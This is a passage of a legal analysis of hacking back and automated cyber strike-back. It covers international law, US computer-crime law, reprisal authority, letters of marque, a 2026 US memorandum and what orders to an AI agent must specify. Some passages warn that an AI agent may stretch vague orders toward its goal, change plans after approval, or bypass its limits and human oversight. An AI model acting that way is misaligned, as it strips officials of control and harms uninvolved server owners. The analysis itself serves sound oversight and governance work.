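A company that strikes on its own initiative cannot rely on retorsion, countermeasures or self-defence. Couzigou finds that these belong to States and, within limits, to international organisations. Companies are not subjects of international law in this sense, so it does not generally forbid them to hack back either, because the duty to respect sovereignty binds States. Individuals can commit international crimes. Couzigou gives the example of a wartime leader who answers a cyber operation by cutting power to hospitals, but she thinks company staff are unlikely to go that far.

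She also looked for a right by analogy, and the closest she found was hot pursuit at sea. A State may chase a foreign ship that has broken its laws in its waters, much as a defender might chase stolen data. Only warships, military aircraft and other craft clearly marked as being on government service may do so, which rules out a company. The analogy would be of little use to a State either, because the chase must stop when the ship enters the territorial sea of its own State or a third State. Stolen files usually end up on a server inside some State's territory, where the right of pursuit would no longer apply.

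Some companies have struck back anyway. Couzigou reports that Google hacked back immediately when intruders tried to steal its intellectual property in late 2009. In 2011, she writes, Facebook's technicians disabled the main server of the Koobface gang, which had been spreading malware through Facebook.

For a company in the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a "protected computer" intentionally without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to intentionally damage such a computer without authorisation by sending it a program or command. Damage includes any impairment of the availability of a system or its data, so locking a server for six hours can count as damage, just as wiping it can. Protected computers include machines abroad whose use affects US commerce or communication. The Act has no exception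 for victims defending themselves.

The Act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a federal, state or local law-enforcement agency or by a US intelligence agency. This exception lifts the criminal ban from activity that another source of law has authorised, but gives no agency a new power to strike. It does not mention private companies. A firm that works for an agency might argue that its work is the agency's activity, but a firm that only reports its strike to the police afterwards has no such argument.

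In 2017 members of the House of Representatives introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act to change this position. The bill would have let the victim of a persistent intrusion enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, monitor their behaviour or disrupt the attack. Congress did not pass it. Even if it had, the company would have faced the law of the country where the server was. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties, 65 when Couzigou wrote, to criminalise unauthorised access. Its explanatory report accepts that ordinary defences such as consent, self-defence or necessity may exclude liability, but Couzigou found no party that had read the Convention as authorising hacking back. A company could raise such a defence before one court after one strike, but it could hardly rely on it to leave an automatic system running against servers in dozens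 of countries.

### Whether entering a foreign server breaches sovereignty

A State's strike needs an excuse only if it breaches a duty, and States disagree about whether entering a foreign computer breaches one. In 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that sovereignty is fundamental to the international system but creates no separate rule against interfering in another State's networks. In the British view, an operation is unlawful only when it amounts to a use of force or to prohibited intervention, which means coercing another State in matters it may decide for itself. When Schmitt wrote, no other State had publicly taken this position, although a senior US defence lawyer had shown some sympathy for it. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, New Zealand and Iran are among the many States that treat sovereignty as a binding rule.

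Those States set the threshold at different points. France and Iran seem to treat any unauthorised entry into their systems as a breach. The African Union's member States adopted a common position in 2024 that likewise recognises no minimum level of harm. New Zealand does not regard every intrusion as a breach. Schmitt finds wide agreement that causing physical damage is a breach, and a prevailing view that causing permanent loss of a system's function is too. There is no settled view on lesser effects.

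The dispute over sovereignty matters most for the mildest responses. Copying evidence from a server or closing one session might breach nothing under the British view but be unlawful under the French one. An action that breaches nothing is retorsion, so the conditions for countermeasures do not apply. Whether a six-hour suspension breaches sovereignty is contested, but most States that accept sovereignty as a rule would treat erasing a machine so thoroughly that it stops working as a breach. The owner of an agent that strikes automatically will not know in advance which country the server is in, so the owner has to either apply the strictest view everywhere or set a different limit for each country.

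Schmitt also describes a breach of sovereignty that requires no damage. Enforcing criminal law in a territory is a function of the State that governs it. If police software in one country detects a crime, enters the criminals' machines in another and disables them, it usurps that function unless the second State has consented. A police agency may therefore breach sovereignty by striking abroad even if it limits the damage.

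Defenders are less likely to breach the rule against intervention, which requires an intent to coerce another State on a matter it is free to decide. Schmitt reasons that a State is not free to attack computers in other countries, so a strike that only stops such an attack will rarely count as intervention.

### When the intruder is a criminal group

Many intruders are criminals who act for no State. Their intrusion breaks national criminal law, but it is not an internationally wrongful act, so a government cannot respond to it with a countermeasure. The server they use is still on some State's territory and protected by that State's sovereignty, so the government needs another legal basis to disable it.

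The host State may itself have committed a wrong that justifies countermeasures. Under the duty of due diligence, a State must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other States. If the host State knows about the criminals' server and fails to do what it reasonably could, it breaches that duty, and the injured State may take countermeasures against it. Couzigou accepts this route, and Schmitt thinks the injured State might even be able to direct such a countermeasure at the criminal group itself. The route takes time, because the host State must first know about the server and have a chance to act. Its legal basis is also disputed, because Israel and New Zealand have doubted that due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace.

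A State can plead necessity even if no one has acted wrongfully. Article 25 of the Commission's articles allows a State to breach an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the State whose rights it affects, or of the international community. A State cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the situation. Schmitt considers the plea especially important because the defending State need not know who the intruder is, and because it can excuse harm to a State that did nothing wrong.

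The plea of necessity is hard to use for an automatic strike because the strike must be "the only way" to stop the harm. The plea fails if the victim can stop the harm by isolating its own network, even if isolation costs more. It is unsettled whether necessity can ever excuse force. Schmitt says it cannot and cites article 50, but that article concerns countermeasures, and the Commission took no position on force under necessity.

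Self-defence allows force only against an armed attack. Operations that kill or seriously injure a number of people, or cause major physical destruction, would qualify. According to the Tallinn Manual's experts, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services would not. The United States sets a lower threshold, claiming a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. No State had publicly described a cyber operation as an armed attack when Stroppa surveyed the question in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*.

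There is also a dispute over whether self-defence covers attacks by criminals or terrorists. The International Court of Justice has tied self-defence to attacks by States, or by groups that States send or substantially support. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept self-defence against independent groups. Many of those who accept it would allow force on the host State's territory only if that State is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. A system would need information about the host government to apply this test.

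If the host State consents to the operation, and the operation stays within the terms of that consent, it does not breach the State's sovereignty. The consent must come from the State itself. A hosting company can let an investigator into its own server, which may answer a charge of unauthorised access, but it cannot waive its government's rights. For a government that wants to automate strike-back, advance agreements with the countries that host most of the relevant servers are the most promising legal basis, because they settle the difficult judgement before any attack begins. Each agreement could specify which kinds of server may be targeted, what effects are permitted and who must be notified.

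Police cooperation is the ordinary alternative to striking back. Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime run 24-hour contact points and can ask one another to preserve data quickly. Couzigou is sceptical about the results because foreign authorities may be unwilling to help or short of staff, and most attackers of private companies are never identified. Police channels are therefore a weak means of punishing intruders, but they are more useful for getting a company to take a single server it owns offline.

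### Testing autonomous systems against each ground

In a paper for NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn, Stroppa, then a doctoral researcher, examined whether a system could apply each of the measures a State may use outside armed conflict without a person intervening at the time. She concluded that a system could apply only retorsion this way.

| Ground | What the system would have to establish | Must a State be behind the intrusion? | Use without a person, according to Stroppa |
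|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack, and a response that is necessary, proportionate and prompt | Disputed | Unsuitable |
| Countermeasure | A wrongful act by a particular State, and a commensurate response that can stop when its purpose is met | Yes | Unsuitable |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and no other way to avert it | No | Unsuitable, though some obstacles disappear |
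| Retorsion | That the response itself breaks no obligation | No | Suitable, with caution |

Stroppa's first objection to automated self-defence is that programmers cannot encode the qualitative judgements needed to identify an armed attack. Whether an intrusion is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, including effects outside the network and the strategic situation. She argues that a system that misjudges these may use force unlawfully and set off an escalation. Countermeasures raise similar difficulties, because the system would have to identify a breach of international law and the responsible State, foresee the effects of its strike on connected networks and determine when to stop. Stroppa also holds that the injured State must call on the responsible State to comply even in urgent cases, which would rule out an instant response.

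Stroppa cites the French position that a State may invoke necessity only case by case, as a discretionary political decision, so a rule that triggers the plea automatically would not qualify. The plea might otherwise suit an automated system better, since it does not require the system to attribute the intrusion to anyone.

Retorsion passes because almost none of these conditions apply to it. Her examples include sending warnings to foreign operators, watching intruders through honeypots and slowing their operations down. Most of these can be done from inside the defender's own network, so her conclusion leaves little room for automated strike-back. One example goes further: a system that gains access to the adversary's network and waits for officials to decide what to do there. Mantis does much the same in its counterstrike mode, taking control of the attacker's machine before telling anyone.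 States that regard any unauthorised entry as a breach would not accept either as retorsion.

The Australian paper tests an invented system, Chaos, against the rules on sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and self-defence. It does not cover countermeasures or necessity. Chaos is modelled on Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 DARPA contest in which programs found and repaired their own flaws while exploiting those of their rivals. In the scenario, State A runs Chaos to protect its government networks and critical infrastructure. When State B attacks and blocking fails, Chaos acts inside State B.

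The legal result depends on what Chaos does in State B. If it only traces the attack and collects intelligence, few States would object. Disrupting computers would probably breach State B's sovereignty, and causing significant physical damage would probably also be an unlawful use of force. Self-defence could justify that force, but Chaos would have to attribute the attack to State B, classify it as an armed attack, and determine that neither blocking nor diplomacy would be enough. Programmers could write some of these thresholds into the system in advance, but others depend on political and strategic judgements that, according to the paper, nobody can code.

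In a second, harder scenario, Chaos finds dormant software from State B in the systems that control State A's power grid and dams, at a time of tension between the two. Some States accept a right to act in self-defence before an imminent attack, but to rely on that right, Chaos would have to predict State B's intentions. Chaos could also delete the software, which makes it hard to justify force as necessary.

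The paper contrasts automatic hacking back with planned offensive operations, whose planners know the target and can design the software around the expected effects. An automatic system has to work out the law and the facts during the attack. The paper recommends testing the software rigorously and limiting how long it can run and how far it can spread.

Schmitt gives the strongest reply to both papers. He argues that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law", and that the rules on sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity apply to an autonomous strike exactly as they do to a manual one, with no requirement for a human operator. He thinks even an automatic countermeasure without notice could be lawful if the State can argue convincingly that it had to act at once. It might be able to do so if the only way to stop an attack on critical infrastructure were to use an undisclosed flaw in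 the attacker's systems.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. The Australian paper accepts that using Chaos in self-defence could be lawful if it could make all the required assessments correctly. Schmitt does not claim that existing systems can establish the facts, and he warns that a State relying on one takes the risk of error. Stroppa's argument that qualitative judgement cannot be encoded is also weaker now, because AI agents built on language models can weigh conflicting reports and give reasons, so a system could at least produce an assessment of gravity or proportion. Other parts of her case have held up better. Evidence about who ordered an attack often lies outside any network the agent can see, and a decision reserved to a government remains political however good the model is.

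In *Cyber Warfare and Autonomous Self-Defence*, Grimal and Sundaram (2017) expected that computer networks would eventually defend themselves automatically, but they also suggested relaxing the time limits on self-defence. They asked whether victims who discover malicious software, or learn who planted it, only months after the attack should still be able to respond. If the law allowed this, a State would have less reason to automate its response to attacks that had already done their damage. However, late self-defence risks becoming retaliation, which is why Stroppa treats closeness in time as part of what makes self-defence lawful.

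### The hospital case, sorted three ways

As a private body, the hospital group cannot claim a right of reprisal, whoever the intruder is. If the group is in the United States and no government agency is involved, it would risk a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by cutting the session, suspending the shared server or erasing it. The intruder's identity does affect what the group's government could do on its behalf.

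If the intruder is a foreign intelligence service, the intrusion is a State's act, and if it breaches international law, the hospital's government may take countermeasures against that State. But the rented server is in a third country that has done nothing wrong, so the breach does not excuse violating that country's rights. Cutting the session might still be lawful if the host country, like New Zealand, does not object to every intrusion. Suspending or erasing the server is much harder to defend. The government would do better to target systems inside the responsible State or to respond without a cyber operation. If the encryption led to a number of deaths, the government could also argue that it had suffered an armed attack.

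If the intruder is a criminal group, countermeasures are available only if the host State has failed in its own duties, and it has not had time to do so if it learned of the server 90 seconds ago. The government would then have to rely on the plea of necessity. Public health is an essential interest, and encrypting a hospital group's records may put it in grave and imminent peril. The government would still have to show that isolating the infected computers would not have stopped the encryption, and that nobody could have reached the rental company in time. It would also need to know who the server's other customers are. If the host country's ambulance service is among them, suspending the server could seriously impair an essential interest there, and the plea would fail. The rental company's own staff can cut the session without breaching any State's sovereignty, so a tested emergency contact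 with large hosting companies may be more useful to the hospital than the agent's ability to enter their servers.

If the attacker is a wartime enemy, the law of war applies. Hospitals have special protection in war, so the attack on the records is probably a violation. The armed forces on the hospital's side may strike the server if it is a military objective and the expected harm to the other customers is not excessive. They do not need to justify such a strike as a reprisal. If the server is in a neutral country, they also have duties towards that country. Erasing the other customers' data merely to put pressure on the enemy would break the law of war, and for States bound by Additional Protocol I, the ban on reprisals against civilian objects would probably rule out justifying it as a reprisal. The hospital group has a particular reason to leave its own agent switched off, because medical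 units can lose their protection if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian duties and ignore a warning to stop. An enemy might describe an automatic strike on its servers as such an act.

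## Who may authorise the strike

In the hospital case, only the government could have a right to strike back, and a government acts through particular people. If a duty officer at the national cyber agency orders the strike, the order may be the State's decision or the officer's mistake, depending on who holds the power to decide. Lawyers call the holder of that power the competent authority. The law of belligerent reprisals places the power near the top of the government, while the law of countermeasures lets each State choose who holds it.

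### Wartime reprisals

The central text is Rule 145 of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law. Under the rule, as quoted in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, belligerent reprisals "are subject to stringent conditions" wherever international law does not prohibit them. The study's commentary lists the conditions, which the rule itself does not, and one is that the decision to take a reprisal must come from the highest level of government. The Red Cross lawyers noted that the Oxford Manual of 1880 required only the authorisation of a commander in chief, while later practice pointed to the highest political level. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* also includes authorisation "at government level" among its seven conditions.

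The Yugoslavia tribunal worded the condition slightly differently in its Kupreškić judgment of 2000, which requires a prior decision at the highest political or military level and bars local commanders from making it. A chief of the defence staff could therefore authorise a reprisal under this version, but not under the Red Cross one. The judges classed the decision as one of the special precautions required before a reprisal, so a minister's approval after the strike does not meet the condition.

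The United Kingdom's rule is the most exact, because it puts the steps in order. When it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, the UK reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, or on objects the Protocol protects, with measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid. British forces may do this only to make the enemy stop, only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and "then only after a decision taken at the highest level of government". Under the British military manual of 2004, commanders may not order a reprisal on their own initiative and must send a request to the Ministry of Defence for a minister to clear.

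Not every State was so specific. Greenwood's *The Twilight of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals* (1989) quotes Italy's declaration on the same treaty, which reserves "all means admissible under international law" against serious and systematic violations and names no official. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual treats reprisal as a decision for the national level, and US naval handbooks have reserved it to the President. The US Army's looser 1956 field manual told commanders to consult the highest accessible military authority, but let a subordinate order a reprisal alone if military necessity demanded immediate action. That exception would help the case for automated strikes, but later American manuals assigned the decision to higher authorities.

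Greenwood doubted that the condition was law. He thought it desirable for the highest level to decide, since reprisals can have serious consequences, but called this "more a matter of military discipline than international law". On his view, a colonel's reprisal that met every other condition would be lawful towards the enemy, though the colonel might face a court martial at home. On the Red Cross view, the same reprisal would break the law of war, and those who carried it out might have committed a war crime. A reviewer should assume that the condition is binding, because Greenwood wrote before the Kupreškić judgment, the British reservation and the Red Cross study, all of which require a decision at the highest level.

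High rank alone does not make an order a lawful reprisal, either. Hitler himself issued the Commando Order of 1942, under which German forces executed captured commandos, and Greenwood notes that its secrecy alone made it impossible to justify as a reprisal.

The practical reason for the condition is that a local commander sees one part of the front, may be angry, and cannot judge how the enemy will respond elsewhere. Weck attacked Maziua on a rumour while his governor's order to wait was still on its way. An AI agent does not get angry, but its information is just as limited. It does not include the fact that the foreign ministry is close to a settlement with the other side, or that an intelligence service is secretly watching the server the agent is about to erase.

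### Countermeasures and the choice of official

The International Law Commission's articles do not specify who within a State may decide to take countermeasures. Under article 49, the actor must be the injured State. Article 52 requires that State to give notice of "any decision to take countermeasures", so the drafters assumed that someone would decide. A president, a minister or the head of a cyber agency may therefore do so if national law gives them the power.

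A State can be responsible for a strike ordered by an official who lacked the power to authorise it, because it is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. It is much less clear that the State could defend such a strike as a countermeasure. A countermeasure must aim to make the other State comply with its obligations, and the government would have trouble proving that aim if nobody with a say in its foreign policy had decided to strike.

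Governments give this authority to different levels of office. A French law of 2013 allows State services to answer an attack on systems vital to the nation by entering the attacking systems and neutralising the effects, under conditions that the prime minister sets. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that in 2018 the first Trump administration in the United States scrapped a directive that had required thorough consultation between agencies before cyber operations. The directive's replacement was meant to give military commanders more freedom to act. Neither arrangement conflicts with the articles, and the French one clearly provides for general conditions that officials apply to later cases. So anyone who must approve an automated countermeasure system needs to see a domestic document,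 such as a statute, decree or written delegation, that gives a particular office the power to order this kind of act.

### Letters of marque

Governments once authorised private people to carry out reprisals. In medieval Europe, a merchant robbed by a foreigner first sought justice in the robber's country. If the courts there failed him, his own ruler could issue a letter that let him seize goods from the robber's countrymen up to the value of his loss. Without the letter, the seizure was robbery. These peacetime letters died out during the eighteenth century. By then governments mainly used letters of marque in war, to commission privateers, which were privately owned armed ships that hunted enemy merchant vessels for profit.

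A privateer's authority depended on a commission, a set of instructions and a bond. Under the American law of 1812, owners applied for a commission by describing the ship and its crew, and the President issued instructions on captains' conduct. The owners and the captain also gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, which they could lose if they broke the law or the instructions. The captain had to keep a journal. The captors could sell a captured ship and its cargo only after a prize court had ruled the capture lawful.

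A wartime letter of marque was a standing authorisation, since the President did not know in advance which ships the privateer would take. It worked, as far as it did, because a captain examined each ship before seizing it and a judge reviewed the seizure afterwards. The older peacetime letter was closer to a true reprisal, because a ruler granted it for one known wrong, after a demand for redress had failed, and capped it at the amount of the loss.

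Privateers were hard to control and easily confused with pirates, and in 1856 the main European naval powers agreed in the Declaration of Paris to abolish privateering. The United States refused to join, but it has issued no letters of marque since the War of 1812. Its Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant them.

### The American memorandum of August 2026

The idea came back as losses to online crime grew. Defense One (2026) reported in April that executives and officials had spent a year of closed-door meetings discussing whether companies should hack for the government, inspired by letters of marque. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had seemed to reject this in March, telling an audience he was "not talking about" companies taking part in an offensive campaign. But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational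 Crime*, the government's March cyber strategy called for the government to "unleash the private sector".

On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, that sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The Department of Homeland Security's National Coordination Center runs the programme. Companies act on the government's behalf so that their work can fall within the law-enforcement exception in US computer-crime law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has directly decided whether the exception protects a private contractor.

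Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, can approve operations. They must coordinate with each other, review every operations package, and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. Companies may propose targets but not choose them. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, from the law firm Wiley, therefore concludes that the memorandum seems to avoid authorising hack-back. Companies outside the programme gain no authority from it. *License to Hack*, a guide from the law firm Crowell, advises them to check that even their decoys do not reach beyond their own network, and to ask their security suppliers whether they plan to join. A hospital whose supplier joined would still have no right to let its own agent strike.

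The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes". Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not settle whether a more senior official could approve such operations or whether they are prohibited outright. Either way, the directors must judge beforehand what a strike is likely to do, which for a shared server means knowing who else relies on it.

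Each company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Officials must evaluate each company at least once a year. A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, reduce the harm to the people it should not have affected, and immediately notify the Center, which tells the Justice Department. Because this duty begins only on discovery, a company that monitors its agent poorly will be late to stop. The memorandum's examples of an overrun all involve a US person, a machine in the United States, or a machine that a US person controls. They do not include a clinic in another country whose server goes down by mistake, and the memorandum gives outsiders no rights enforceable in court.

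One sentence of the memorandum provides that the Center "shall likewise utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. One of those requirements is that the directors approve every package in writing, so software may fill in the forms, look for clashes with other agencies' operations or rank targets, but it may not approve a package in their place. The sentence is addressed to the Center, and nothing in the published text stops a company from using an AI agent to carry out a package once the directors have approved it.

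The published text also does not define a package or limit its size. Cooper and Chertoff take the word to mean a proposal that identifies targets and procedures. A package could cover a single server or every server that a ransomware group uses over the next thirty days. In the second case, one signature would amount to a standing authorisation, and the agent would decide which machines belonged to the group.

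The operating procedures, due by 11 October 2026, should settle who may authorise a strike. On 15 October DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Defense* coverage had earlier described the Justice Department as working through the rules, and by late November no public report had recorded the procedures' release. The procedures may exist in secret, because the memorandum ties the workflow and the targeting rules to a classified annex. But the memorandum also forbids any approval that does not comply with the procedures, so until they exist nobody can lawfully approve a strike under the programme.

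In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* (2026), the cyber-policy analyst Tom Uren defended the plan. He argued that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups while hundreds of others go unchallenged, and cited the government's figure of more than $20.8 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. He found the approval process reasonable. He thought fears of escalation were overblown, since even the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, the most damaging cyberattacks to date, had caused no significant problems for the governments behind them. This is weak evidence that the plan would not cause escalation, because those governments denied responsibility, whereas the United States has publicly announced that its contractors will enter foreign networks. Any federal, state, local or tribal agency can suggest targets, but Uren would restrict this to agencies that deal with scams or cybercrime.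 He also wanted more oversight than the programme's annual report, which goes to only two officials.

The programme does not fit the law of reprisals closely. Its targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans, and the directors need not tie a strike to any one intrusion. Its rules also treat a group as independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A countermeasure would require the opposite presumption, because the injured State must establish that another State committed the wrong. The directors' signature can therefore establish who made the decision under American law, but it does not provide a basis in international law for entering the foreign server.

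### Two American bills and a Japanese law

Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (S. 5000) in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill would let the President, or a senior official designated by the President, commission as many private persons and companies as necessary, with "suitable instructions", to use all reasonably necessary means against foreign targets. The President would have to identify each target as responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, or as a sponsor of them, and list it in a public registry. Those commissioned could use malware, and could seize and return stolen assets.

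The bill copies much of the paperwork once required of privateers. Every holder would post a bond, in an amount the President sets, and would keep a log of operations and seizures for at least five years. But the bill creates no prize court, and nobody would have to approve an individual operation beforehand or review it afterwards. Letters would have no fixed expiry date, and the bill does not mention automation. The President could write prior approval, later review, an expiry date or limits on automation into a letter, but would not have to.

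A holder would be immune from lawsuits for any act that the letter "expressly" authorises. A company that let an AI agent choose its own methods would struggle to show that the letter had expressly authorised a step the agent improvised. The immunity would bind only American courts.

The bill also departs from the law of reprisals in its purpose and its use of bounties. Its findings describe letters of marque as a way to "punish, deter, and prevent" wrongs by foreigners, but a reprisal may not punish. The government could take up to 15 per cent of the assets a holder recovers to fund bounties that other holders could claim, and an operator who earns a bounty has a reason to continue after the other side has stopped.

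The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a failed House bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given hacking victims who struck back a defence against criminal charges, without requiring a commission from anyone. Before striking, the victim would have had to notify the FBI and receive an acknowledgement. The notice had to describe the intrusion, the intended target, and the steps the victim would take to preserve evidence and spare intermediaries' computers. The FBI would not have had to assess the plan, although a separate, voluntary pilot scheme would have let companies ask it for an advance review. The victim would therefore have decided whether a wrong had occurred and whether a strike was the right response. The bill would have left victims open to civil suits and expired after two years.

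Laws that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 allow specially designated police officers to enter a server that attackers are using and neutralise the threat, if serious harm would otherwise follow. The prime minister can also order the armed forces to do this against especially organised and planned attacks from abroad. Both the police and the armed forces need advance approval from a new independent commission, whose members the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The police must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a server outside Japan. The government planned to have the whole system operating by 2027.

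In an emergency, the Japanese law lets officers who have no time to get the commission's approval act first and inform it afterwards. This is the closest legal provision to the hospital's problem, but an officer must still conclude that the particular server poses an immediate danger.

| Licence | Who approves | What one approval covers | Safeguard after the strike begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum, White House | Two directors, in writing | One package, of undefined size | Company stops and reports an overrun; bond |
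| Marque bill, US Senate | The President or a designated senior official | Operations against listed targets, with no set end | Bond and a five-year log |
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | Nobody; the FBI acknowledges a notice | The victim's own plan | Civil suits |
| Japan's laws of 2025 | An independent commission, except in emergencies | A measure against attacking servers | Commission reviews emergency measures |

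### Whether a standing authorisation counts as a decision

Under any of these arrangements, if a minister approves a category of strikes in January and an automated system strikes a server in June, it is not obvious that the minister decided on the June strike.

Supporters of pre-approval often point to air defence. Once the crew of a warship or Patriot missile battery switches on its automatic mode, the system fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. The commander who chose the mode is generally taken to have decided to shoot. US policy on autonomous weapons exempts some of these systems from an extra senior review if people supervise them and use them to protect crewed bases or ships from sudden attacks. By the same reasoning, a minister who switches on a strike-back system has decided on every strike it makes.

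Automated missile defence differs from cyber strike-back in what it hits. An incoming missile is itself the attack, and the crew can lawfully shoot it down without knowing who launched it. A strike-back system hits a machine elsewhere that may belong to someone uninvolved, and a reprisal or countermeasure is lawful only against the party that did the wrong. The US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, also expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it offers no precedent for them.

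Human sign-off has also failed in air defence. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A person approved the shot but had no real way to check the system's classification.

Supporters have a better example in an FBI operation of April 2021. Hackers had left hidden access points, known as web shells, on hundreds of American email servers, and many owners had failed to remove them. A federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to send a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. The court did not hear from the owners first, but it knew which files the FBI would delete and what the command would do, and the warrant ran for a limited time. The FBI had no discretion over target or weapon, so this was closer to one sign-off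 on hundreds of machines than to a standing authorisation. The operation does show that an official can responsibly approve many strikes at once if they are identical and nearly harmless.

Reprisal law has a precedent in the British response to unlawful German mine-laying in November 1939. The government issued an Order in Council, a formal decision of the Crown on ministers' advice, which allowed the navy to seize German exports at sea. For years, naval officers applied the order to ships that ministers had never heard of. Ministers had judged the violation and chosen the response, and the officers only had to establish whether a cargo was German.

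This precedent supports a standing order only if the order follows a violation. A reprisal responds to a particular wrong, and someone must judge that wrong before the competent authority can decide how to respond. The British reservation explicitly places the decision after an attack on civilians, a formal warning and the enemy's disregard of that warning. A minister who signs a standing order before these events cannot have taken that decision.

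Defenders of standing authorisation can reply that people often make conditional decisions. The minister decides that the system will strike back if a foreign State attacks a hospital, and the software only detects the attack. This reply succeeds only if the condition in the software matches the legal one. MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, would have responded to patterns of traffic, some of which would have come from criminals, some from researchers and some from a State. If the traffic matched a pattern but the State hit by the strike had committed no violation, the system would have struck without anyone having judged that a wrong had occurred.

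The designers could instead have a language-model agent decide whether a violation had taken place. The two conditions would then match on paper, but the agent would be making a judgement that the Kupreškić judges did not allow even local commanders to make. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the rule limits who may order a reprisal, and it excludes even a colonel with excellent judgement.

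The objection has less force in peacetime. The law of countermeasures does not require the person ordering them to hold a particular rank, and Schmitt does not think that automation alone makes a countermeasure unlawful. A government could order in advance that a system respond in a set way if a named State breaches a named obligation. As far as authority is concerned, the articles do not rule this out. It would still be difficult to establish, in seconds, that the breach occurred and who committed it.

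Even then, the government loses some discretion. States may take countermeasures but are never obliged to, and a government may hold back because talks are going well or because an ally asks it to. An automatic system takes the countermeasure every time, unless someone remembers to switch it off before the next intrusion. Standing orders can also be extended beyond the reasons for them, as the British order was. Greenwood records that Britain applied the reprisals to Italy by an order of 11 June 1940. Italy had declared war only the day before, so its own conduct at sea can hardly have been the reason.

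Critics of the American programme make a related objection, that approving a strike in advance does not amount to supervising it. The memorandum says companies must act "under the supervision of the Federal Government", but the only step it requires of an official before a strike is written approval. The published text does not require anyone in government to monitor the operation as it runs, and the company itself must notice and report any overrun. This matters more with an AI agent, which may change its plan after approval. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent which bypasses its limits or human oversight would by definition be acting outside government supervision. The company could then face substantial liability, because a recent Supreme Court decision denies contractors immunity for conduct that the government did not specifically order or authorise.

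There are two serious replies to this objection. The first is that officials who approve a category of strike in advance can take weeks and consult lawyers and engineers, while a duty officer during an attack may have ninety seconds and a summary written by the agent itself. Advance approval is therefore probably the better way to decide what kinds of strike are acceptable. The second reply, from Uren, is that other agencies have their own reasons to check proposals carefully. An intelligence service, for example, will object to a package if the contractors might disrupt its operations. These replies show that the initial choice can be a good one, but they answer only half of the objection because neither gives anyone the means to halt a strike that is going wrong.

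On the evidence so far, a standing authorisation can count as the authority's decision if the authority has already determined that a violation occurred, named the adversary and defined the response so narrowly that the agent only has to recognise the target. In war, an order given before the violation does not meet these conditions. In peacetime it may, but the State bears the risk of every factual error. In both cases an official needs to be able to follow the operation and stop it, because otherwise the authority's decision governs only the first few seconds of what the agent does.

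### What an order to a machine has to specify

A human officer given a vague order uses common sense and asks when in doubt, but an AI agent may interpret it in whatever way advances its goal. The agent's order therefore has to be more complete than a privateer's instructions were. The operator can also use each part of the order to determine when the authority has ended.

| Part of the order | What it has to state | Sign that the authority has lapsed |
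|---|---|---|
| Target | The machines or accounts, the party responsible, and the violation that the strike answers | The machine has a new user, or new evidence points to someone else |
| Act | The permitted actions, with everything else forbidden | The agent needs a step that the order does not list |
| Ceiling | The most harm the strike may cause, such as minutes offline or number of other users affected | The harm reaches the limit, or the agent can no longer measure it |
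| Expiry | A date and hour, and any event that ends the order sooner | The time passes, the attack stops, or the two governments settle |
| Responsible official | A name, an office, the source of the power, and a way to reach the person | The official withdraws the order, leaves office or cannot be reached |

Cloud companies pass an internet address from one customer to the next, sometimes within minutes, so a strike order that identifies a server only by its address may soon apply to a stranger's server. An order that names a group, such as "the attackers' servers", is worse because it lets the agent decide who belongs to the group, a decision the official was supposed to make.

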